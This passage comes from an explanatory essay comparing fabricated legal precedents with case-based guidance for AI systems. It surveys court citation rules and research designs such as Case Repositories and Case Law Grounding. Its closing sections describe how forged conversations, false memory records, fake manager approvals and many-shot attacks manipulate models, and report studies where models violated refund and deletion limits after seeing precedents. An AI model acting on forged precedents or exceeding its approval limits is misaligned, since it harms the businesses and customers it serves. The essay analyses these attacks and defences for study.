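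The database can't include invented cases that nobody noticed, and it doesn't try to cover fake citations that people made up without AI. Not every entry involves a punishment. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, analyzed the 2,184 cases listed on October 12, 2026. Of these, 1,492 were American, and 885 of those involved people representing themselves. Another 587 American cases involved lawyers, but only 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

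The overall number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. Models have improved, but the latest figure is hard to interpret. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, a drop of nearly half from the third. Some of that drop may disappear as Charlotin learns of more decisions. Courts can also take months to rule on a bad filing, so the count lags behind what lawyers are doing now.

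In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reported in October that a separate tracker for Britain had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

Invented citations are far more numerous in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. This may be partly because a scientific paper has no opposing lawyer who gains by showing that its sources don't exist.

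### Why readers accepted them

The False Decretals survived for almost 800 years before Blondel proved they were forged, while Avianca's lawyers needed two weeks to challenge Schwartz's cases. Pseudo-Isidore's forgeries were much better than ChatGPT's in 2023, but his readers were also much less able to check them. A medieval lawyer had no complete register of papal letters, so a letter he could find nowhere else might just be rare. Benedict took advantage of this with his story about the neglected archive at Mainz. Schwartz made the same excuse for his missing case, but by 2023 anybody with access to a legal database could check it.

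Both kinds of forgery also looked the way readers expected. Pseudo-Isidore attributed his letters to real popes and placed them among genuine ones in a collection of church law. ChatGPT supplied case names, courts, judges, docket numbers and page references, and Schwartz said these details helped convince him. Such details take almost no effort to invent, so they are poor evidence of authenticity unless someone checks them against an independent record.

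The invented authorities were also unusually relevant. Schwartz asked for federal cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, and ChatGPT invented them. In Pseudo-Isidore's forgeries, early popes ruled on the problems of ninth-century Frankish bishops. Real precedents rarely fit so well, because earlier judges were deciding different disputes. A perfect match is therefore a good reason to look up the original, though it does not prove that the precedent is fake.

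Pseudo-Isidore intended to deceive his readers, whereas Schwartz seems at first to have believed in his cases. The precedents are fake either way, but intent affects both the punishment a court chooses and which remedies work. The threat of prison may deter a deliberate forger but has little effect on someone who believes his citations are genuine, so he needs a duty to check them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a recent court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The same article mentions a 2025 study in which specialized legal research tools still produced errors 17 to 33% of the time, so lawyers who use these tools still need to check their citations.

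Checking a citation takes far longer than inventing one. If it takes five minutes to find a case and confirm what it says, checking the 45 cases in *Al-Haroun* would take almost four hours, while a chatbot can list them in seconds. If the person who files the list skips this work, the other side has to do it, and the judge may have to do it again. Avianca's lawyers did not ask for their costs in *Mata*, and Castel's $5,000 penalty went to the court, so the airline bore the expense of exposing the fakes. The council in *Ayinde* did seek its costs. Among the American cases involving lawyers that Vaquill AI analyzed, the median payment in cases that had one was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though these figures mix penalties with the other side's legal fees.

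Exposing a forgery does not settle what should happen to the claims it supported. The future Pope Pius II conceded in a 1453 tract that the Donation was a forgery, but argued that the papacy owed its lands to Charlemagne instead. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, lawyers deleted their fake citations but left the statements of law that had depended on them. The court called this a coverup and did not accept it as a correction.

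A language model that reads an invented dialogue, or a false task record in its memory, is in much the same position as a reader of Gratian. Courts now catch many invented citations because they have independent records and opposing parties have a reason to search them. An assistant answering a customer has no opposing party to warn it, can check only the records its developer connects, and has to reply within seconds. Unlike a lawyer who invents a citation, a customer who forges a conversation doesn't risk losing a professional license.

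## Court rules on which decisions may be cited

Lawyers can also get into trouble for citing real decisions. In 2025, a California appeals court penalized one side partly for relying on three unpublished opinions in its opening brief and three more in its reply. *Appellate sanctions imposed* (2025), a post on a blog about southern California's appeals courts, reports that the lawyers had also misquoted cases and cited the wrong pages of the record. But the court objected to the six opinions only because California generally doesn't let parties cite unpublished opinions. The opinion announcing the penalty is also unpublished, so lawyers can't cite it in most other cases.

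### Why appeals courts began to mark opinions

"Unpublished" is a misleading word. Richard Arnold, a judge on the Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, explained in *Unpublished Opinions* (1999) that anyone could obtain his court's unpublished opinions, which were free on its website. The court just didn't send them to a publisher for printing in the bound volumes of cases. The court also had a rule that these opinions "are not precedent and parties generally should not cite them".

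These courts usually decide appeals in panels of three judges. The marking matters because a published panel opinion binds every later panel in the same circuit. Only the full court, sitting "en banc", or the Supreme Court can overrule it, so a careless sentence in a published opinion can cause trouble for years.

In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which governs the lower federal courts, recommended that judges publish only opinions of general value as precedents. The appeals courts disposed of 10,669 cases in 1970 and 51,194 in 1997, while the number of judgeships rose only from 97 to 167. The workload per judgeship therefore grew from about 110 cases to about 307.

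Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, described how his court handled its caseload in *Proposed Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1* (2004), a letter to the committee in charge of appeals procedure. The court was deciding more than 5,000 cases a year, nearly 85% of them in unpublished rulings. For many of these, staff attorneys presented a finished draft to three judges, who spent an average of five or ten minutes on each case. A panel could issue 100 to 150 such rulings in a session of two or three days. A published opinion might go through 70 or 80 drafts over several months.

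Kozinski believed the judges reached the right result in the quick cases. But they had no time to consider how a lawyer might later interpret the wording, which they probably hadn't written. He called citing such a ruling as the view of the whole court a "particularly subtle and insidious form of fraud." On this account, the citation comes close to a fabricated precedent, because it attributes the reasoning in a real text to judges who never endorsed it. "Fraud" still seems too strong, because three judges did approve the ruling and the losing party had to obey it.

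Arnold doubted that any decision lacks value as a precedent. Suppose a lawyer argues that an earlier case doesn't apply because the court heard it on a Tuesday and is hearing this one on a Wednesday. If the court rejects that argument, it reaches a small conclusion of law, that the day of the week is irrelevant. Arnold made an exception for cases where both sides agree that an earlier published opinion governs, and he accepted that easy cases don't deserve long explanations.

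Arnold worried more that a panel unable to answer a good argument might be tempted to reject it in a short unpublished opinion, since it would never have to apply the same reasoning to anyone else. He did not accuse any judge of this, but he gave an example of an important question decided in an unpublished opinion. In *United States v. Kocourek*, a panel of his court upheld a federal law on stolen firearms in one unpublished paragraph, so the law's constitutionality was officially still an open question in the Eighth Circuit.

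Arnold also complained that lawyers could not even remind the court of a similar case it had decided the day before. He overstated the rule, which he quoted in full. It let parties cite an unpublished opinion if it was persuasive on an important issue and no published opinion would serve as well.

### *Anastasoff v. United States*

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts only "judicial power". Arnold ended his essay by asking whether judges are still exercising that kind of power if they can disregard what they did yesterday without giving a reason.

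He was able to answer it the following year. Faye Anastasoff had mailed a claim for a $6,436 tax refund just before the three-year deadline, but the tax authority received it one day late. The government cited *Christie v. United States*, an unpublished Eighth Circuit opinion from 1992 that had ruled against a taxpayer on the same point. Under the court's rule, the panel was free to ignore *Christie*.

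In an opinion by Arnold, the panel held the rule unconstitutional. It reasoned that the framers of the Constitution had understood judicial power as limited by precedent, so a court could not allow itself to ignore its own decisions. *Christie* therefore bound the panel, and Anastasoff lost. While her appeal was pending, another federal appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion from *Christie* in a similar case, *Weisbart v. United States*, but the panel believed it had no authority to consider which court was right.

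Anastasoff asked the full court to rehear the case. Before it could, the government paid her $11,437.32, including interest, and accepted the *Weisbart* rule. The full court then vacated, or canceled, the panel's decision because no dispute remained. Arnold (2000) also wrote the full court's opinion, *Faye Anastasoff, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee*. "We sit to decide cases, not issues," he explained, leaving the constitutional question open.

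Both sides of the argument can use this outcome. *Christie*, a short opinion that the court had never meant as a precedent, nearly cost Anastasoff her refund, and within months even the government had abandoned the opinion's reasoning. But if *Christie* had been a published precedent from the start, other taxpayers and judges would have had eight years to challenge it.

### The reply in *Hart v. Massanari*

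*Anastasoff* still had some influence after it was vacated. In a Social Security case before the Ninth Circuit, a lawyer cited *Rice v. Chater*, an unpublished ruling with a printed notice restricting its citation. When the court ordered him to explain why it should not discipline him, he relied on *Anastasoff* to argue that the restriction might be unconstitutional. In *Hart v. Massanari*, Kozinski (2001) acknowledged that *Anastasoff* had "persuasive force" though it was no longer binding, and set out to rebut it.

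He argued that the words "judicial Power" probably describe what courts do rather than prescribe how they must do it. As far as he could tell, no earlier court had read the phrase as limiting how courts work. Even if it did, eighteenth-century customs would be a poor guide to what the limits are. Juries then could often decide questions of law as well as fact, and judges could hear appeals against their own decisions, but nobody thinks the Constitution requires courts to return to those practices.

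Kozinski also denied that the Ninth Circuit's rule freed judges from precedent. Published opinions still bound every panel, and the rule only let a panel choose whether its own ruling would bind others. This is a good answer to the fear that judges could do whatever they liked, but it is less convincing against Arnold's narrower worry, because the judges who might want to keep a weak decision from becoming precedent are the ones who choose whether it does.

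The court upheld its rule but did not punish the lawyer, who had challenged it in good faith. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, sided with *Hart* in 2002.

### Permission to cite without binding force

The committee Kozinski wrote to wanted to let lawyers cite unpublished opinions in every federal appeals court, and it succeeded. Under *Rule 32.1. Citing Judicial Dispositions*, federal courts may not prohibit or restrict the citation of federal opinions marked "unpublished", "non-precedential" or the like and issued on or after January 1, 2007. Each court's local rules still govern the citation of older opinions, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Fed. R. App. P. 32.1*, so the rule does not cover *Rice*, which dates from 1996.

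Rule 32.1 does not specify how much weight judges should give unpublished opinions. A lawyer can now cite a similar unpublished case to a panel, and the panel can still decide differently. The rule didn't settle the constitutional question in *Anastasoff*, because that question was about whether those opinions are binding.

Kozinski had argued that this separation was impossible. A lawyer could copy the reasoning of an unpublished ruling into her brief without citing it. He thought that if she wanted to cite it, she must want the added weight of three judges' names, which is what precedent means.

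However, courts often cite decisions that can't bind them. One circuit's decisions never bind another, but the Fifth Circuit found *Kocourek* on a computer and cited it as persuasive when it upheld the same firearms law. Kozinski had himself treated *Anastasoff* as persuasive but not binding.

Kozinski's practical point is harder to dismiss. Trial judges know the appeals court will review their work, so they hesitate to ignore anything with its judges' names on it. He had read transcripts in which a judge and the lawyers spent page after page debating a phrase that probably came from a law clerk. A "not precedent" label may not stop people from treating a ruling as precedent. A ban on citation keeps the ruling out of the argument, much as Motwani's software blocked actions that relied on untrusted records instead of only labeling them.

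Rule 32.1 also requires a party citing an opinion that is not in a publicly accessible electronic database to file a copy with the court and give one to the other side. This saves a poorer opponent from having to search for the opinion and lets everyone read the cited passage in context. It does less to show that the opinion is genuine, because the copy comes from the party who benefits from it. ChatGPT wrote most of the copies that the lawyers in *Mata* submitted, so a doubtful copy still needs to be checked against the issuing court's records.

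### Hidden law and unequal access

Critics of citation bans complained of "secret law". Kozinski replied that anyone could read the unpublished rulings and that the Supreme Court could review them, as it did when it reversed one in 2003. He added that his court had spent years looking for contradictions among them and had asked lawyers to report any, but had found none. This is somewhat reassuring, although the court was reviewing its own rulings.

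Arnold also accepted that the opinions were public, but he objected that judges disavowed them, which created what he called a "vast underground body of law". If two people bring the same claim in successive years and only the first wins, a citation ban can prevent the second from pointing to the first case. The court may have a good reason for treating them differently, but nobody can require it to explain.

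Levin also makes a fairness argument for the other side in *Fairness and precedent*, a commentary on *Anastasoff*. Levin notes that more than three-quarters of the cases that federal appeals courts decided on the merits ended in unpublished opinions. If all of these became precedents, lawyers would have to search them, and clients with more money could pay for more searching. Levin concludes that poorer litigants would suffer most, from the cost and from the delays as judges wrote more carefully.

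This argument is strongest against making every opinion binding. If a rule only permits citation, a court can ignore a marginal ruling that one side spent a lot of money to find. A ban on citation can also hurt a poor litigant who has already found a case just like hers. Cheaper searching reduces poor litigants' disadvantage, though someone still has to read the results.

### California's ban and the power to depublish

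California kept its ban, since Rule 32.1 governs only federal courts. Its rule bars both judges and parties from relying on unpublished appeals opinions in other cases. It makes exceptions where the opinion already settled something in the same case or between the same parties, and for some criminal and disciplinary proceedings against the same person. These exceptions prevent people from reopening a matter a court has already decided, or let a court see how another court dealt with the same defendant, so they have little to do with precedent.

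The number of unpublished opinions helps explain the ban on citing them. In mid-November 2026, California Courts' *Unpublished/Non-Citable Opinions* web page listed 1,457 from the previous 60 days, all of which the public can read.

The state's supreme court can also depublish an opinion that a lower court published. Anyone may request this in a letter of up to ten pages within 30 days after the decision becomes final, and the court can act without a request. Depublication doesn't change the result for the parties and, under the rules, isn't a judgment about whether the decision was correct. The court can therefore depublish an opinion with a sensible result but dangerously broad wording without rehearing the case. *Rule 8.1105* also lets the court depublish only part of an opinion after it has agreed to review the case.

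An opinion's status can change more than once. Until 2016, a published opinion automatically became uncitable when the state supreme court agreed to review the case. Now it can normally still be cited as potentially persuasive during the review, and anyone who cites it must mention the review. Once the review ends, the opinion generally binds lower courts again, except where it conflicts with the supreme court's decision.

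Sometimes the court instead orders the lower court to vacate its opinion and reconsider. According to the California Supreme Court's *Publication and Citation of Appellate Opinions; Service of Requests for Depublication* (2026), an opinion already in the bound volumes stays there but loses even its persuasive value. A reader will find a genuine opinion in an official publication, with no sign on the page that it was vacated.

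The ban also makes it harder to correct the lower courts. The state supreme court mainly takes cases to resolve conflicts or settle important questions, and unpublished opinions rarely meet this standard, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Unpublished Opinions in California State Courts*. A lawyer normally can't cite a series of them to show that the lower courts disagree. In February 2026, the supreme court asked for comments on letting lawyers cite unpublished opinions to show such disagreement or to show that an opinion deserves publication. The change was due to take effect on July 1, but At the Lectern's *Unpublished-opinion-citation rule proposal still percolating* (2026) reported on July 6 that the court was still considering it.

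### The English practice directions

English courts restrict citation by the type of decision and by where it was reported. In April 2001 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Woolf, issued a practice direction, a set of binding instructions on court procedure, because electronic publication was putting too many cases before the courts. The direction covers judgments from hearings that only one side attended, applications for permission to appeal, decisions that a claim is merely arguable, and most county court cases. Lawyers may not cite these judgments unless they expressly state that they establish a new principle or extend the law. For judgments that predate the direction, a clear indication that they do so is enough.

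A judgment in one of these categories cannot be cited unless the judge deliberately makes it citable. The direction also requires lawyers to state which proposition of law each case supports and to identify the passages that support it. If they cite several cases for the same proposition, they must explain why.

A second direction, from March 2012, ranks the published reports. If a case appears in the official Law Reports, lawyers must cite that version. Otherwise they move down a list of other series, and they use an official transcript only if no report exists. They should not usually cite an unreported case unless it contains a relevant statement of principle that no reported case provides. The directions limit what lawyers may put before a judge but don't change which courts bind which, so a higher court's decision can bind a lower one in England even if it is unreported.

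### Five separate devices

These systems combine five devices that could also work separately.

| Device | Example | Main question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Official list | The bound volumes of California's Official Reports | Authenticity, and authority if cases outside the list don't count |
| Named issuing body | A circuit's panels, bound by its published opinions | Authority |
| Public copy | An opinion in an open database | Authenticity |
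| Marker of weight | "Not precedent" on a ruling, or an English judge's statement that a case extends the law | Authority |
| Withdrawal | Vacatur and depublication | Authority from then on |

An official list is good evidence that a decision is authentic only if someone independent of the parties controls what enters it. California's Reporter of Decisions receives opinions directly from the appeals courts and sends the edited versions back for approval. Naming the issuing body can also help, because a reader who doubts a decision can ask that body about it. The court in *Mata* did this when it asked the appeals court's clerk about *Varghese*.

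A notice or a withdrawal works only if the reader sees it. The notice on *Rice* was part of the ruling, so anyone who obtained the full text saw it. A later withdrawal can't change copies people already have, so a reader needs a current list as well as an authentic text.

None of the five establishes whether a cited case is relevant. A public copy lets readers compare the facts, and the English duty to state the proposition each case supports makes a bad comparison easier to spot, but a judge still has to decide how similar the cases are. Restricting citation can make this harder. If a court excludes most of its decisions, the closest case a lawyer may cite will often be less similar to hers than one she may not. Kozinski accepted this drawback and wanted trial judges to reason from the published opinions even when an unpublished one had applied the same law to apparently similar facts.

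## Two proposals for guiding AI by decided cases

Courts produce precedents as they settle disputes, but a developer who wants to guide a model by precedents has to collect or write them first. The result is a case-based specification, which uses decided examples, alone or alongside rules, to state how the model should behave. Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed one design for building a collection of cases and another for using past cases to decide new ones.

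### Building a collection

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe the first design. They tried it on legal advice, with funding from OpenAI.

They began with 33 questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. One comes from the owner of a mobile game company that has millions of American users, runs ads and sells its users' data. The owner asks what the company's legal strategy should cover.

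They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts from the US and UK. The experts discussed which of five kinds of reply would be appropriate: a warning that the question may break the AI's content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice that cites laws, or a follow-up question. They also discussed which facts affected their view. For the game company, these included whether any players were minors, where the company operated and what data its advertisers collected.

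GPT-4 wrote new cases by varying one such fact at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company.

In the last step, members of the public rate each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also edit a case, for instance to remove nonsense that GPT-4 introduced, and the edited case then becomes available for rating.

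Cases that differ in only one fact could help clarify the holding in the $104 refund case. Suppose people approve the refund when the shop overcharged the customer by mistake, but reject it when the only difference is that the extra $4 is compensation for a late parcel. Together, the two judgments suggest that the billing error was the reason for the exception, which neither could show alone.

Feng and colleagues explain how to make a casebook, but they report no test of a model that uses their cases, so they provide no evidence that a casebook improves a model's behavior. They were also still working out how many ratings and edits would be enough.

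### Deciding a new case from old ones

Two of the same researchers developed the other design. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide each decision into three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** Software turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 15 past cases with the most similar embeddings.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each of these cases as a precedent for the new one or as not applicable.
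3. **Decide.** Software adopts the most common outcome among the selected cases. If there is a tie, the most similar case among the tied outcomes decides.

Suppose the shop used this method for a $130 refund request. If the model selected three past cases, two approved and one refused, the software would approve the refund. If it selected one of each, the software would follow the more similar one. If it selected none, the software would follow the most similar of the 15 cases, which is odd because the model has just classified that case as inapplicable. A shop would probably do better to send such a request to a manager.

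Chen and Zhang compared this method with written rules on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, where the correct answer was what the community's moderators had done. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, where the correct answer was the average rating from a particular group of people. They recruited 35 participants from Reddit and 60 from Prolific, a website for paid surveys. They also ran both methods on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now outdated.

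The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

| Group whose decisions the method tried to match | Human participants | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
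| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but the human test on Reddit comments was small, with 30 comments from r/AmItheAsshole, 20 from r/Games and 10 from r/Coronavirus. The rules were also at a disadvantage in the toxicity task. The past cases came from the group in question, but both groups had the same list of rules, which couldn't reflect any difference between them. The correct answers were the groups' own decisions, so the results show how well each method reproduces a group's judgment, which may itself be mistaken or unfair.

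The software's accuracy stopped improving at about three retrieved cases for one toxicity group and five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Chen and Zhang advise against retrieving very few cases, because the results were unpredictable with only one or three.

Whether the cases were binding seemed to matter more. After selecting precedents, the human participants gave their own verdict, which could depart from those precedents. In the four groups where binding cases had clearly beaten rules, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on rules. The pattern was reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts beat rules by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community was an exception because it tolerates ambiguous comments. They didn't test free verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo because they couldn't fit all the precedents into one prompt,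 though today's context windows should make that easier.

Chen and Zhang argue that the selection step makes decisions easier to audit because it leaves a record of which cases the decider relied on. They also hope it will focus the decider on comparing facts instead of on the outcome. But their prompt shows the model how each old case came out while asking whether the case is relevant, so a model that already favored approving a refund could select the approvals and reject the refusals.

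### Caputo's argument for combining principles and cases

Chen and Zhang expect rules and cases to complement each other. Caputo, who has since begun working with the University of Washington team, argues that neither is enough alone. A rule against vehicles in the park needs examples to settle what counts as a vehicle, but examples need explanation too. Caputo borrows an illustration from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat before entering church and his son has to work out which part of this to copy.

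Caputo finds the first problem in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback from another AI that follows a written list of principles. In one experiment, the list contained little more than an instruction to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was surprisingly good at recognizing harm, but the researchers acknowledged that they had left the AI to decide what the principle meant.

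He finds the second problem in Case Repositories. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the experts choose which differences to explore. If they vary the users' ages but never their incomes, the collection can't show whether the public thinks income matters.

His solution is to start from principles the public has chosen. Anthropic had already gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people and reduced them to 75 principles. Caputo would have a language model write cases that test the limits of each principle, then ask people whether it applies and why. Their answers would become fixed points for later decisions. When people who favor different principles agree about a case, the model could follow that answer without settling which principle is right. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". Caputo also wants higher-ranking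 principles, including protections for minorities, to settle conflicts between the others.

Removing the experts may not solve the problem. If a language model writes the cases, the variations it tends to produce determine which differences people consider, and if it never varies income, the same gap remains. The reasons people give could help, since a participant might mention income unprompted. Caputo reports no test of the combined approach and calls for experiments.

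He also doesn't consider hostile users of a case-based system. He mentions jailbreaks and other attacks only as a weakness of models trained on human feedback. The people in his proposal have different values, but he doesn't discuss anyone who might judge a case dishonestly so they can rely on it later.

### The worked examples in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI already combines rules with cases. Its Model Spec illustrates many principles with a short request, a reply that follows the principle and usually one that breaks it. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The reply that follows the principle starts on the plan, while the other insists on discussing the ethics of the business first.

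OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company uses only a few such examples and often chooses hard requests near "an important decision boundary". The examples also show the style of reply OpenAI wants, which is difficult to describe in a rule.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the examples added in October 2026 miss this target. His main new criticism is that they have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. He made a similar complaint in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, his review of an earlier version, where he asked for "least convenient world" examples that show where the line should be.

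An answer is overdetermined when several reasons would each be enough to justify it. Suppose the shop's casebook contained a refusal to pay $5,000 to a customer who admits that her $20 parcel arrived on time and undamaged. Everyone would agree with the refusal, but the reason could be the amount, the shop's lack of fault, or both. The case therefore doesn't help the assistant decide whether to pay $130 for a parcel that did arrive late.

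If requests again lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with an approval at 0.1 and a refusal at 0.9, the line could be anywhere between those two points. Replacing them with an approval at 0.45 and a refusal at 0.55 narrows the possible range to a tenth of the scale without adding any examples.

Easy examples are still useful for showing the right tone, and OpenAI deliberately leaves out complications that would distract from the main conflict. Hard cases take more work because people have to agree on the answer. But OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real agreement once they write down the trade-offs precisely, which suggests that harder examples would be feasible. Mowshowitz still considers the document solid overall.

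OpenAI also uses cases to test its models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 important points in the Model Spec. Each conversation has a note explaining what counts as compliance. In one, a developer has limited a bot to one haiku per reply and the user asks for three, so only a reply with one haiku passes. The researchers checked these notes against replies that people had labeled as compliant or not. The tests use everyday requests and leave out adversarial ones, so a high score doesn't show that a model would resist a fabricated precedent.

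### Training data, a fixed prompt or a searchable store

A developer can put the same case in three different places. One is the training data, where it influences the model's parameters. Customers cannot edit it there during a conversation, but nobody can easily tell which case led to a particular reply, and withdrawing a case may require more training. Caputo expects developers to use case repositories as training data.

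A developer can also put cases in a fixed prompt that opens every conversation, as the shop could do with a few polite refusals. Such cases are easy to inspect and replace, but they take up space in the context window, and the model gets the same few whatever the customer asks.

Case Law Grounding instead keeps its cases in a store and searches it for each request. The store can hold far more cases than a prompt, and a correction to a case can take effect at the next request. Like persistent memory, the store is vulnerable to planted records, so the developer has to control who can write to it.

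Feng and colleagues designed their repository to be independent of any particular model, so a developer could use its cases in any of these places. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, but also trains its models toward the behavior it describes.

### Who can add or change a case

The designs give different people control over the cases.

| Design | Who can add a case | Who can alter one | How cases reach a decision | Do the model's decisions become cases? |
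|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Repositories | Researchers, using GPT-4 and the experts' advice | Members of the public who take part | Left open | No, though new questions from users may |
| Case Law Grounding | Researchers, from a group's past decisions | No procedure described | Similarity search, then selection by a person or model | Not in the experiments |
| Caputo's proposal | A language model writes cases and the public judges them | No procedure described | The model reasons from the judged cases | No, only people's judgments do |
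| Model Spec examples | OpenAI, after internal review | OpenAI, after internal review | Staff choose them in advance | Not automatically |

At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose a change, but people from several departments have to approve the final version. Case Repositories is much more open, since an ordinary participant can rewrite the facts of a case. Other participants can then rate the new version, which makes this openness less risky, but Feng and colleagues don't explain how they would detect participants who coordinated their ratings.

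None of the four automatically turns the model's own replies into precedents, a major difference from courts whose published opinions bind later panels. In Chen and Zhang's experiments the collection was fixed, so a series of permissive decisions could not loosen the standard applied to the next request.

Users can still influence what a collection covers. Feng and colleagues want to add questions that have no close precedent and have experts and the public keep contributing. When OpenAI released an earlier version of the Model Spec, it planned to add more test cases, especially ones "uncovered through real-world use". Under both proposals, a user can supply the facts of a future case, but someone else decides the right answer.

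## Whether guidance by cases makes manipulation easier or harder

The table lists the main kinds of misleading precedent, the question each one failed and the remedies that at least partly worked.

| Precedent | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented dialogues in a many-shot attack | Authenticity and authority | A warning or refusal at the end of the prompt; training on the attack |
| Forged conversation history | Authenticity and authority | History kept on the server, or signed |
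| Claim that a manager approved | Authority, often authenticity too | Confirmation from the manager; a check in the payment system |
| Another agent's accepted cheat | Authority | Early warnings; a fresh context |
| False record in memory | Authenticity and authority | Source labels that the software enforces |
| Chain of ever larger refunds | Relevance | Comparing the total with the original rule |
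| The False Decretals | Authenticity | Comparison with later texts |
| Citations invented by a chatbot | Authenticity | Court records, and an opponent who checks them |
| Unpublished opinions | Authority | Rules on what lawyers may cite |

Records and software can settle most questions about whether a precedent is authentic and has authority. Relevance is harder to judge because someone has to compare the precedent with the current request, and a case-based specification makes a model do this for every request. This practice might make the model better at noticing a bad comparison, but it might also make the model more likely to follow any case it sees, including one that a customer invented.

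### The argument that cases make manipulation easier

The worry about forged cases has four steps:

1. A model taught by cases learns to give weight to text in the form of a case.
2. Users can supply text in that form.
3. The model can't reliably tell a user's cases from the developer's.
4. A forged case therefore has more influence on this model than on one taught by rules.

Any increase in the influence of forged cases has to be measured against their influence on models without case guidance, which is already large. Many-shot attacks worked on ordinary chat models in 2024 and still work on some.

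*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) is the closest test of false precedents. In it, models decided requests under written criteria while shown three past cases. The experimenters varied the cases' recorded outcomes separately from their facts, so some outcomes contradicted the criteria. In four of seven models, decisions shifted toward the recorded outcomes. Approval rates for new requests were around 40 percentage points higher when the past cases were recorded as approved than when they were recorded as denied. The difference was about as large for requests that the model usually decided one way as for doubtful ones.

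Even a correct precedent can mislead a model. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models queues of ten tasks. In one version, the model approves refunds, and any refund above its limit needs a manager's approval. The third request exceeds the limit but has a named manager's approval, so paying it is correct. The seventh is similar but has no approval. They compared this queue with one where the third request was an ordinary refund, and ran similar tests on deleting files and removing software packages.

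Violations became more common in all 13 models. They rose from 5% to 53% of runs for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and from 0.5% to 23% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from none to 4 in 1,536 for Seed-OSS-36B. These figures are for the setting with the largest effect in each model, with reasoning turned off. Violations also became more common as the approved refund got closer in amount to the prohibited one.

Models can be manipulated with fabricated examples even without a casebook. Guidance by cases could increase this vulnerability, but a developer who avoids cases for fear of forged ones would still be left with most of it.

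Users who can type into a chat can supply text in the form of a case. But if the system consults only a store of cases that users can't edit, they can't add to the cases it uses.

Models vary in whether they can tell sources apart. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text into assistant, user and system messages in 25 open models. In 13 models, internal activity distinguished the assistant message from the others, and seven of those 13 also identified the message as their own when asked. Qwen3.8-27B claimed its own messages with 77% probability and messages from other sources with at most 7%.

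One of the seven models was gpt-oss-20b, in which Ye and colleagues had found that style outweighs role labels. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues kept the wording identical, so only the label could make a difference. Ye and colleagues let style and label conflict, as they can in a forgery, where the forger controls the style. Li and colleagues' test also counted any text with the assistant label as the model's own, whoever wrote it, so recognizing the label doesn't protect against a forged assistant message.

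A model may also recognize a source without trusting it any less. In the approval experiment, the recorded outcomes had an effect of 41 to 46 points whether the past cases arrived in a user message, an assistant message or a tool result. This supports the worry better than any confusion about labels does, because it suggests that correct labels alone won't make a model discount a customer's precedent.

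One objection to cases that doesn't depend on forgery is that analogy gives a customer more to argue from. The shop's limit is a single sentence, while a casebook with 40 approvals offers 40 starting points. If each had an independent 2% chance of supporting a successful bad argument, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%.

Real attempts are not independent, though, as Tian and colleagues found when they repeated requests. After a correct precedent, Qwen3.5-4B let through about 30% of the prohibited items. If every attempt were independent and every item equally vulnerable, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time. When the researchers tried each of a new set of items ten times, at least one attempt succeeded for only 45 to 48% of the items, because some got through easily and others hardly ever did. Similarly, forty approvals would give a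 customer fewer than 40 independent chances, and the assistant could also argue from the casebook's refusals.

The other objection is that a public casebook helps attackers find the approval closest to what they want and copy its format. This is true, but rules are often public too, and attackers can learn much about a secret policy by sending requests. Secrecy would also keep honest customers from learning what they can ask for, and outsiders from pointing out bad cases.

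### The argument that cases make manipulation harder

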